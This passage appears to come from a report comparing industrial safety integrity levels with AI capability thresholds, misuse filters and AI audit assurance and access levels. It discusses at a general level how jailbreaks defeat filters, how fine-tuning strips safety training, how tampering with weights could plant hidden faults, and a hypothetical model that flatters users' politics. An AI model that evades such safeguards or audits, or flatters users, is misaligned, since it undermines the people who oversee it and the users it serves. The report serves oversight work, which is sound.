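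Moving the last answer in the diagram down by one class usually lowers the result by one SIL, which makes the allowed failure probability ten times higher. The verbal classes therefore imply numerical values. A team should set its classes so that the results agree with a tolerable accident frequency, and an assessor should ask to see how it did so. Otherwise two competent teams can reach different SILs because one classes a weekly inspection as "rare" exposure and the other as "frequent".

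ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, formally requires a similar method. It grades severity from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Exposure is how likely a vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. The standard assigns each combination an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or no level.

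*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reproduces the full table, in which the level depends on the sum of the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives no level. Only one of the 36 combinations leads to D, and half lead to no level. Lohn's examples of ASIL D include an airbag that inflates for no reason and some failures in which a car steers itself. Failed brake lights are ASIL B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A.

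The automotive level depends on who is driving, because it takes controllability into account. If a carmaker automates more of the driving, the person in the seat is less ready to step in, so the same component may need a higher ASIL. Carmakers can also combine components, as the engineers did with the relief valve. Two ASIL B components can together meet an ASIL D requirement if they are sufficiently independent.

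DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has a more direct rule. It assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is the most severe, the reverse of the order for cars. The failure rates below are Lohn's approximate equivalents.

| Effect of failure | Software level | Approximate failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ |
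| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ |
| No effect | E | above 10⁻³ |

The letter does not depend on how often the dangerous situation arises. This makes the level easier to agree on, because the developer and the assessor need to settle only what would happen if the software failed, but a rare situation and a common one can then lead to the same work. Lohn warns against treating any of these levels as just a tolerable failure rate, and quotes a caution from DO-178C that nobody can quantify software errors as they can random hardware failures. The rates are targets for the aircraft's functions, while the letter determines how carefully the developers must write and check the software.

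### What a level sets off

Lundteigen explains why engineers need a safety integrity level (SIL) as well as a calculated failure probability. The probability gives them a target but no guidance on how to design the hardware, write the software or train the staff, and it leaves out some kinds of failure. The SIL addresses these limits by setting how much care the developers must take.

IEC 61508 contains tables that rate techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL). Some techniques are mandatory. Project management is required at every SIL, but its required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Other ratings change with the level. The standard makes no recommendation about systematic or automated checks for error-prone uses of a programming language at SIL 1 and 2, but highly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4. A developer who omits a "highly recommended"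 technique must explain why, and one who uses a "not recommended" technique should justify it.

Manufacturers build some of these rules into their tools. Engineers can program one of ABB's safety controllers in several languages, but ABB allows one of those languages, which describes sequences of steps, only up to SIL 2. The programming tool will not load a program that breaks certain rules for its level into the controller. An assessor can check this kind of restriction in minutes.

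The standard also rates artificial intelligence. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, found that it does not recommend AI from SIL 2 upwards, because AI makes correctness, predictability and testability harder to achieve. At SIL 1, as Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) note in *AI at work*, the standard neither recommends nor discourages AI for correcting faults. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI at all, which is stricter than the ratings.

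Higher levels also require redundant hardware. Under one of the standard's two routes to meeting this requirement, each part of a SIL 3 function must keep working after one component fails, and each part of a SIL 4 function must keep working after two fail.

Higher levels also require more paperwork. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the standard for American mines, using only SIL 1 to SIL 3. At every level the assessor checks the hazard analysis and whether each test traces back to it. From SIL 2 the assessor also looks for tests that cover every branch of the program, and at SIL 3 for tests of each software unit, design reviews and an independent validator. Sammarco and Fries recommend that an assessor return every year at SIL 2 and every six months at SIL 3. They classify shortcomings by whether the evidence is missing, insufficient or inappropriate,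 so that the manufacturer knows what to do next.

The level also determines who may do the assessing. IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition of Part 1, sets these minimums for assessing the design and construction of a safety system.

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Minimum | Minimum for familiar designs | Insufficient | Insufficient |
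| Independent department | No recommendation | Minimum for novel or complex designs | Minimum for familiar designs | Insufficient |
| Independent organisation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Minimum for novel or complex designs | Minimum |

An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments directly responsible for that work, and an independent organisation has separate management and resources. The 2010 edition keeps the same pattern, judging by the version in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from a maker of control systems.

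At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the draft gives a choice between two degrees of independence for the assessor. Inexperience with similar designs, complexity, new technology and a lack of standard features all favour the more independent one. For other stages of the work, including the hazard analysis, the draft uses a separate table that sets the minimum independence by how many people a failure might injure or kill. This is sensible because the hazard analysis produces the SIL. If the SIL also determined who checked the analysis, a team that underestimated a hazard would get a less independent assessor.

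At SIL 4, the "independent organisation" may be a skilled safety body within the same company, if its management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. ISO 26262, which has its own scale of independence in Part 2, does not require an outside company either. Even at ASIL D, the assessor need only be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. Many manufacturers still hire outside certifiers such as TÜV or Exida, whose certificates help them sell to customers in several industries.

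Under the IEC draft, assessors must have access to everyone involved in any stage of the work and to all relevant information and equipment. They must carry out an assessment before the hazards are present, and they end by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. In practice they rely on sampling. Lundteigen describes an assessment that takes one or two people a few days to prepare and one or two days on site, during which they spot-check the main documents and interview staff. Assessors may therefore examine only a small part of what they are entitled to see, but the developer does not know in advance which documents they will open.

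### How much testing a failure target needs

At the lower levels, an assessor can tell reasonably well whether the function fails too often by testing it, without reviewing the paperwork.

Suppose the function fails on a fraction p of demands, and testers present it with n demands that are independent of one another and typical of real use. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that remains plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

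(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. If the true probability were higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The tank's function may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, so the testers need about 6,000 demands without a failure. Real jams occur once in ten years, so waiting for that many would take 60,000 years. Testers can instead simulate a jam every ten minutes and finish in about six weeks. If the function fails once during testing, they need about 9,500 demands in total to support the same limit.

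A test run without failures is also hard to achieve, even for a good system. A function that fails once in 4,000 demands is twice as reliable as the tank requires, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 6,000 demands without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, a function needs to be several times more reliable than the target.

For functions that run continuously, the chance of running for t hours without failure at a failure rate of λ per hour is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/t. The table shows how much testing is needed to demonstrate that the failure rate is within the maximum allowed at each SIL.

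| Level | Failure-free demands | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 34,000 years |

The last entry corresponds to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Aviation's figure for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, would take about 340,000 years.

If 34,000 identical machines run for a year without a dangerous failure, they provide the same evidence as one machine running for 34,000 years without one. But the machines normally have to be in service, so the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Lundteigen quotes a suggestion from Exida that a maker who relies on field experience should have 30 million hours of it, spread over at least ten applications. For a product with 1,000 units in use, this takes 3.4 years. If none of them failed dangerously in that time, the result would support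 a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The maker also depends on its customers to report every failure, and an upgrade to the software or hardware can invalidate the whole record.

The test demands must also resemble real ones. Six thousand simulated jams on a clean, warm test bench are weak evidence of how a sensor will perform after a winter outdoors. The formula has no term for the difference between test and real conditions, so the limit it gives can look precise and still be wrong for the plant.

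In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined what people can predict about software from a period of operation without failures. Suppose an assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. An assessor who wants confidence in a billion hours must either observe close to a billion hours without a failure or have other strong reasons to expect a very low failure rate.

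Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the same year about software on which lives depend. As a possible solution, they considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and having the versions vote on the output. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their modest failure probabilities to get a tiny one. But programmers working on the same task may make the same mistakes, and testing cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either.

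### Why assessors rely on the development process

Hardware components wear out at rates that engineers can measure and combine. Software fails instead because of a mistake present from the beginning in its specification, design or code, and a spare copy contains the same mistake.

Carrone illustrates this with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket had two identical computers to work out its position and movement, with one standing by in case the other failed. This arrangement would have been excellent protection against random wear. But both computers ran software from the earlier Ariane 4, and both tried to convert a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The standby computer shut down first, and the active one followed 72 milliseconds later. The main flight computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles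 to one side, and the rocket broke up.

To prevent such mistakes, developers have to write clear specifications, review designs and check the assumptions behind any code they reuse. These activities leave records that an assessor can inspect. Carrone treats the hourly failure targets as a guide to how rigorous the development must be, because nobody can show that a software-based system has met them.

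Carrone accepts almost entirely the standing criticism that following a process does not prove a failure rate. Developers may follow every appropriate technique and still miss the target rate, and they could not prove that they had met it even if they did. The choice of techniques for each SIL also rests on value judgements about what would make a claim reasonable. But Carrone argues that evidence about the process still increases confidence in the system, even when it is too weak to show that the target has been met.

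That reply is fair but limited, because the tables provide no way to calculate how much confidence each technique adds. Two assessors may agree that the developers did everything on the list and still disagree about whether the function fails once in 1,000 demands or once in 10,000. Unfavorable evidence is more decisive. An assessor who finds that nobody traced the tests back to the hazards has good reason to reject the claim, even if the function has never failed.

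The standard also requires the operator to keep checking after startup. Staff record failures, recalculate the failure probability from experience, and act if it exceeds the limit for the SIL. One remedy is to test the function more often. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ and staff test the function every τ hours, it will be out of order about λτ/2 of the time. With one hidden fault per million hours and a yearly test, the function fails about once in 230 demands, which is SIL 2. With a monthly test, it fails about once in 2,700 demands, which on paper meets the tank's requirement of one in 2,000. The equipment is no more reliable than before, as Lundteigen points out. How often it fails on demand now depends on staff carrying out the test every month.

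## Where AI capability levels resemble integrity levels and where they do not

Like safety integrity levels (SILs), Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels attach stricter protections to greater danger. An engineer who knows SILs might therefore mistake them for the same scheme. The table compares these capability levels with SILs.

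| | Safety integrity level (SIL) | AI capability level |
|---|---|---|
| What has the level | One safety function, such as the shut-off on a tank's inlet | A whole model |
| What raises it | A wider gap between the unprotected risk and the tolerable risk | More dangerous ability, judged from tests |
| What it demands | A maximum failure rate, and stricter design, testing and management | Security for the weights, limits on access, filters on answers |
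| How people measure success | Calculations and tests of failure, plus records of the development process | Mostly the developer's argument that the protections are enough |
| Who must check | Someone whose independence rises with the level | The developer, plus any outside review its policy promises |

### The argument for the resemblance

AI capability levels and integrity levels both require more care as the possible harm grows. In functional safety, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the level corresponds to the rigour of development, and a component whose faults could be catastrophic gets the highest level. Both schemes also set the requirements in advance, which makes it harder for a team facing a deadline to lower them. Finally, both allow a dangerous activity under certain conditions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability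 thresholds as a kind of risk acceptance criterion, under which a developer may proceed if its model is below the threshold or has adequate protections. Similarly, an operator may run a tank that could burst if its shut-off is reliable enough.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this comparison from a safety engineering perspective in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. They call developers' levels a "potential analogue" of SILs, and think equivalent standards for particular AI hazards could make it clearer what developers must do and how to measure it.

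Feakins and colleagues also have reservations about the analogy. SILs are usually based on industry standards, whereas AI developers wrote their own levels under voluntary commitments. Engineers have long had doubts about SILs even in their own field. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems as uncertain as advanced AI. Their support for the analogy is therefore modest, and they offer it as a suggestion for research in one paragraph of a paper on another subject.

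Carmakers all look up their integrity levels in the same table, but AI developers have no common standard, and this already affects which models trigger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares two models released in April 2026 that testers had set to work on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten tries, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classed its model as High and introduced safeguards. Although Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, it triggered no safeguards under Anthropic's policy, which has no cyber threshold.

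### When an AI performs the safety function

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) asked whether an AI system can itself hold a SIL. They worked at Siemens' railway business and the certifier TÜV Rheinland, and they considered AI that controls equipment, such as a nursing robot that carries patients. They concluded that the kind of controller makes no difference, because engineers treat it as a black box and set its SIL by what would happen if it failed. An assistance system that a person can always override normally needs no SIL.

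Braband and Schäbe assess a trained model differently from ordinary software. They regard it as a statistical procedure that will get some proportion of its decisions wrong, so they give it a share of the allowed failures. In their SIL 1 example, the allowed 0.1 failures per demand are split equally between the hardware and the AI, at 0.05 each. Half of the AI's share covers wrong decisions, and the other half covers the chance that the training sample did not represent the world accurately.

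The mathematics is awkward even though the AI in that example only sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. For anything larger, the assessor would need to see the model itself and evidence that its training data resemble real conditions. A good operating record could in principle replace this analysis, but SIL 4 would require 300 million hours without a failure. Braband and Schäbe suggest that engineers avoid the difficulty either by using AI only where its failures hurt nobody or by adding a simple conventional system, with the necessary SIL, that blocks the AI's dangerous decisions.

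A misuse filter is an AI that performs a safety function, so this analysis fits the filter better than the model behind it. But neither solution is available for the filter. The developer installed it to prevent harm to people, so its failures could hurt them, and nobody knows how to write a simple rule that reliably recognises help with a weapon.

Adler and Klaes (2022) are more pessimistic. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, they argue that the SIL method, in which the level determines the safety measures, can hardly be applied to machine learning. They would instead have developers use evidence about each system to argue that it is safe.

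### Where the comparison breaks down

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on the Copenhagen Metro, speed control has a safety integrity level (SIL) of 4 and door management has a SIL of 3. One train can have both levels because each SIL applies to a particular function. An AI capability level instead grades the hazard itself. At a plant that stores gas, the nearest equivalent is the amount of gas in the tank and the number of people working beside it, which engineers need to know before they can calculate a SIL.

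Who can use a model matters to an auditor because the same capability level can call for very different safeguards. A model has the same abilities whether twenty vetted laboratories or the whole public can use it, but a filter has far more misuse to stop when the model is public. Anterola and colleagues similarly say that a model too dangerous for public access because of its potential use in cyberattacks might be acceptable for internal use.

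A SIL also sets a numerical target, while safety policies mostly state aims, such as OpenAI's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Developers can report a filter's accuracy, but that figure means little unless they also report how often the filter has to work. In Lohn's image-recognition example, a system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so it needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach even the lowest level in aviation. Similarly, if a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and an attacker makes 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

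Real attempts to get past a filter are not independent, and this is probably the deepest difference. Unlike gas pressure acting on a sensor, people look for blind spots, and once one of them finds a trick that works, they can repeat it and pass it on. A filter that has failed in one attempt per thousand may then fail in nearly all of them, although nobody has changed its code. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from adversaries. A misuse filter has to do both. Braband and Schäbe's failure budget assumes that future inputs will resemble the training data, but attackers deliberately look for inputs that do not.

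*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of this problem by measuring effort. Paid attackers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how many hours each success takes. The developer then estimates how many would-be criminals would spend that long. Effort is a better measure than a failure rate because it allows for people who keep trying. It still needs constant updating, since a published jailbreak can cut the hours to almost nothing. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of independent attempts each year.

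Engineers also know a plant's main hazards while they are designing it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that classical risk assessment, including the tradition of IEC 61508, assumes that people can broadly identify in advance how a system may fail. A model's abilities, however, become clear only after training. In Khlaaf's words, the design determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A general-purpose model also has no defined range of use, whereas aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

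Plants can also behave in ways their designers didn't expect, and AI developers at least write their thresholds before they know which model will cross them. But a SIL mostly requires care during development, and by the time tests reveal a model's capability level, much of its development is over. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases on these grounds. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it stayed in the air during tests. They want evidence from every stage of a model's development, including what the developer left out of the training data. For a capability level to guide development as a SIL does, a developer would have to forecast the level before training and follow the standard for that level from the start.

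### A requirement for a misuse filter

Suppose a developer wants to write an integrity-style requirement for a filter that stops customers from getting help with biological weapons. The calculation follows the one for the tank, with invented numbers. It uses Clymer and colleagues' definition of a serious attempt, which is one that somebody spends more than two weeks on.

- Forty people a year make a serious attempt using the model.
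- Full help from the model would add one percentage point to each person's chance of causing a catastrophe.
- Society will tolerate one extra catastrophe from this route in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 a year.

Without a filter, there would be 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 extra catastrophes a year, which is 2,000 times too many. So:

allowed probability of failure per attempt = 0.0002 ÷ (40 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻⁴

This is one attempt in 2,000, the same as for the tank. The requirement might read: "While the model is on sale, no more than one serious attempt in 2,000 on each route open to customers shall obtain the help that the unfiltered model would give."

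A filter that fails once in 2,000 attempts is SIL 3 in the per-demand column of the standard's table. But at forty attempts a year the per-hour column applies instead, and there 0.02 failures a year is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, or SIL 1. The same filter gets a different SIL depending on the column, so the developer should state the failure rate and leave out the label.

Testing to this standard would take a great deal of work. If ten skilled attackers all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the filter's failure probability is still 26%. Lowering that limit to one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 attempts with no successes. At 100 hours each, those attempts would take 600,000 hours, or more than 300 years of full-time work for one person. Automated attackers could run the attempts much faster, but thousands of variations on one idea do not count as thousands of independent attempts.

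Adding a second layer, such as training the model to refuse, may not be enough for the developer to reach the target. If each layer misses one attempt in 50 and they fail independently, both will miss only one in 2,500. *SAGE* (2026), which sets out a mathematical framework for layered safeguards, warns against multiplying miss rates this way, because layers that share training data or an underlying model tend to fail together. If one attempt in 500 uses a trick that beats both layers, the pair will miss at least one in 500, however much the developer improves each layer against other attempts. Only removing the shared weakness can lower that limit, for instance by building the layers from different models and data.

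The larger trouble is with the inputs:

- **Attempts.** Anterola and colleagues put the historical frequency of sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero. That says little about how many people would try once a model made it easier.
- **Added chance of success.** Nobody has observed anyone go the whole way from an idea to an attack with a model's help. Experts can estimate each stage, but there are no attacks against which to correct their estimates.
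- **Tolerable frequency.** Somebody has to decide this, and no body with the authority to do so has set a figure.
- **The filter's failure probability.** Testers can estimate this for the attacks they know about. They cannot do so for a jailbreak that someone will invent next spring.

These gaps make the result very uncertain. If the number of attempts could be between 4 and 400 a year, and the added chance between 0.1 and 10 percentage points, the allowed failure probability ranges from one in 20 to one in 200,000. A mediocre filter might meet the first limit, but the second is stricter than SIL 4, and engineers who got such an answer would redesign the plant.

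Cybersecurity has better data, and Anterola and colleagues completed a similar calculation for it. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm. To keep this below $1 billion, access restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. However, their starting figure for the worldwide cost of cybercrime has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and their estimates of how much each kind of restriction helps are assumptions. They offer the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test and do not claim that any existing safeguard meets it. An auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept the wrong person, how often misuse escapes monitoring, and how often jailbreaks and the use of stolen accounts succeed.

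### What safety policies could borrow

Developers could start requiring more independent checkers at higher capability levels now, because this needs no failure data. A policy might accept a separate department as the checker at its lowest threshold and require a separate organisation at its highest. Whoever checks a threshold determination should be as independent as the potential harm warrants, as in the IEC draft's rule for hazard analyses, regardless of the level the developer arrives at.

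Traceable evidence could also carry over to AI. Like the mine-safety assessors, an AI auditor could ask which route to a weapon each attack on the filter was meant to cover. Feakins and colleagues show how to lay this out as a diagram that runs from a claim about catastrophic harm, through each hazardous event and its controls, to the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", where people use such documents only to approve a decision without scrutiny. The diagram is useful only if the assessor tries to find faults in the links between its parts.

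The tables of recommended techniques would not transfer to AI, because many of the methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification, do not work on trained models. Khlaaf noted in 2023 that equivalents had yet to be developed. Selling a "SIL 3 filter" would also be misleading, since the label would imply evidence that does not exist.

Written targets are more contentious. Khlaaf warns that people who borrow the vocabulary of safety without its rigour can create a false sense of assurance, and an invented failure rate could do that. It could also suit the developer, because assuming 4 attempts a year rather than 400 makes the requirement a hundred times easier to meet, and the result still looks scientific. Anterola and colleagues declined to propose a working numerical threshold for biological risk.

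The reply is that a developer that declares its safeguards sufficient has already judged how many people will attack them and how often they can be allowed to fail. Leaving that judgement unwritten does not make it more accurate, and an auditor cannot check an unstated target. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

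The reply is the better argument for an auditor if the developer presents its numbers as assumptions and gives a range for each. The auditor can then report what would have to be true for the safeguards to be good enough. Under the other assumptions above, ten failed attacks on the filter would support the requirement only if serious attempts occurred about once every thirteen years.

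## Choosing a level of assurance and the access it needs

The conclusions an auditor can draw also depend on how much the developer let her see, and for how long. Two auditors may both report "no evidence of dangerous capability" even though one spent three days with the public chatbot and the other spent a year with the weights, training records and staff. Readers need a way to tell those reports apart, and the developer and auditor need to decide beforehand which kind of audit the claim requires.

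### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 rate the audit itself, whereas a safety integrity level sets a requirement for a piece of equipment. An AAL-3 audit could therefore find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
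| Scope | One system | One or more systems, and company practices | All the company's activities | All activities, including the chips and buildings |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off | Some internals; every safeguard removable | Full internals of every model | Full internals, plus tamper-evident logs |
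| Access to the company | Written statements, organisation chart, a few interviews | Decision records, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Any record, process or person | Surprise inspections by several independent teams |
| Taken on trust | Most of what the company states | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat |
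| Conclusion it can support | Three weeks of testing found no sign of the ability | The company's tests are reproducible, and it followed its release rule | No hidden training run exceeded the agreed size | The company kept its restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

An AAL-1 auditor would probably catch a model that writes working attack code under standard tests. She would miss an ability that appears only under skilled elicitation, or a safety procedure that exists only on paper. At AAL-2 she reruns a sample of the tests herself, so she could discover that the company had reported only its favourable results. She would still miss a system the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

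Much of the extra work at higher levels goes into preventing what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which people mistake a correct finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. Even a careful audit of the best-known model leaves out the developer's unfinished models, copies adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The audited model can also become more dangerous a week later, without any change to its weights, if someone gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.

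Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Elsewhere, however, they describe AAL-3 as at least "very difficult" and only AAL-4 as infeasible. Their tentative earliest dates were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if large investments began soon. They made these judgements before developers' pledges, later in 2026, to admit embedded evaluators.

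### What each kind of access can show

A statement of compliance depends on four claims: the threshold is clear, the model is on the stated side of it, the safeguards are in place, and the safeguards are good enough. Each kind of access helps a verifier check some of these claims but not others.

An outsider who has access only to the public product can test whether the safeguards are good enough, mainly by trying to break them. But she learns little about whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, because a refusal looks much the same whether the model lacks the capability or a safeguard blocks the answer. She could miss a crossing that the developer has not declared. She also cannot start until the model is released, and usage limits may keep her samples too small to be informative.

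A programming interface (API) lets an auditor send thousands of questions automatically, often before release, which gives her some evidence about which side of the threshold the model is on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evidence improves if she can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because this helps her tell whether the model refused or was unable to answer. She may still miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was under the model, let her estimate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear.

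To test a threshold determination properly, the auditor needs a version of the model that does not refuse requests and has no filters. If she can also switch on each filter separately, she can measure how much protection it adds. She may still miss an ability that appears only after further training, or a difference between the version she tested and the released one.

Fine-tuning, or training the model further on chosen examples, can reveal dormant abilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have almost entirely undone models' safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Fine-tuning therefore tests both the threshold determination and whether the safeguards would survive if customers could retrain the model or thieves took the weights. But a badly run attempt can be mistaken for a lack of ability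 in the model. Developers often spend weeks or months finding settings that work, so an auditor who has to start from nothing may well fail even if the model has the ability.

With access to the weights and internals, an evaluator can test the safeguards' adequacy more demandingly, because she can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely instead of guessing. She can also examine what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has said he is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than a collection of neutral answers. But she learns nothing this way about the company's other models, or about whether the company runs the filters it describes.

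An auditor needs access to the company's records, however deep her access to the model. Training records help her judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, because they can show that test questions were in the training data and made a score meaningless. Together with accounts of the company's computing power, they can also reveal undisclosed training runs. She could still miss a run that the company left out of both, and at the lower assurance levels she has to take the computing accounts on trust.

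Evaluation logs show whether the developer ran the tests it describes, how hard it tried to elicit the model's capabilities, and whether it dropped unfavourable runs. They are among the best evidence of how the developer decided whether the model had reached a capability threshold, but they cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to test.

Staff can explain how they interpreted a vague threshold, which helps the auditor judge whether it is well defined. They can also tell her which filters run where, and she can compare their account with system settings and logs to check that the safeguards are in place. She will miss whatever they do not know or choose not to tell her. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and random sampling of logs as partial remedies.

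Even good access is of limited use without enough time for testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The usual labels for access are also unreliable. "Black-box" generally means queries only, "grey-box" means some internals, and "white-box" means all of them. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining these labels with the amount of information supplied. These levels are easy to confuse with the AALs. Charnock and colleagues class log-probabilities as grey-box, but Brundage and colleagues include the equivalent numbers in the "black-box" access of AAL-1. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do.

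### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a model cannot audit it rigorously. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors choose those they think relevant and miss failures that only odd inputs trigger. Auditors also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. Their results depend on how they phrase the questions, and a developer that knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached the answer.

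The paper also warns that a weak audit can do harm by giving regulators and the public false grounds for trusting a system. If query-only audits become the norm, regulators may write them into their rules. Several of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which has an interest in getting deeper access. The paper's 2024 description of current practice is still mostly accurate. In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had only query access, though a few government institutes had seen chains of thought and internal documents.

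*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least query access. Queries show how the system behaves in practice, work regardless of how it is built, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than queries.

The two positions suit different claims, so they conflict less than they appear to. Queries are the right evidence for a claim about what customers can get out of a product, because that is a claim about its behaviour. A capability threshold concerns what the model could do with its safeguards removed and with skilled people drawing out its abilities, and Casper and colleagues are right that a customer's queries cannot establish that. Their case for examining internals is less complete. A failed white-box attack is better evidence than a failed black-box attack, but it does not prove that no attack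 would work. A thorough understanding of the model's workings could in principle show that an ability is absent but, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to achieve this for large models.

### Why developers limit access

Developers limit access mainly to prevent theft of the weights, loss of trade secrets and the spread of dangerous information. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The report draws on 39 experts, some from AI developers, and had Google's support. It rates how much each kind of access would help someone steal, copy, alter or misuse a model.

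The ability to change a model's weights gets the worst risk ratings overall, because an intruder could plant a hidden fault or strip out the safety training. Reading the weights is rated high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Access to training data is rated high risk for helping a rival reconstruct the developer's methods. Even plain queries carry a medium risk of theft, since a competitor can train a copy on the answers, and a high risk of helping someone find jailbreaks.

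Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator could also use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Casper and colleagues argue, however, that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk to its secrets, because companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. They also suspect that developers want to avoid the embarrassment and legal liability that deeper audits might bring.

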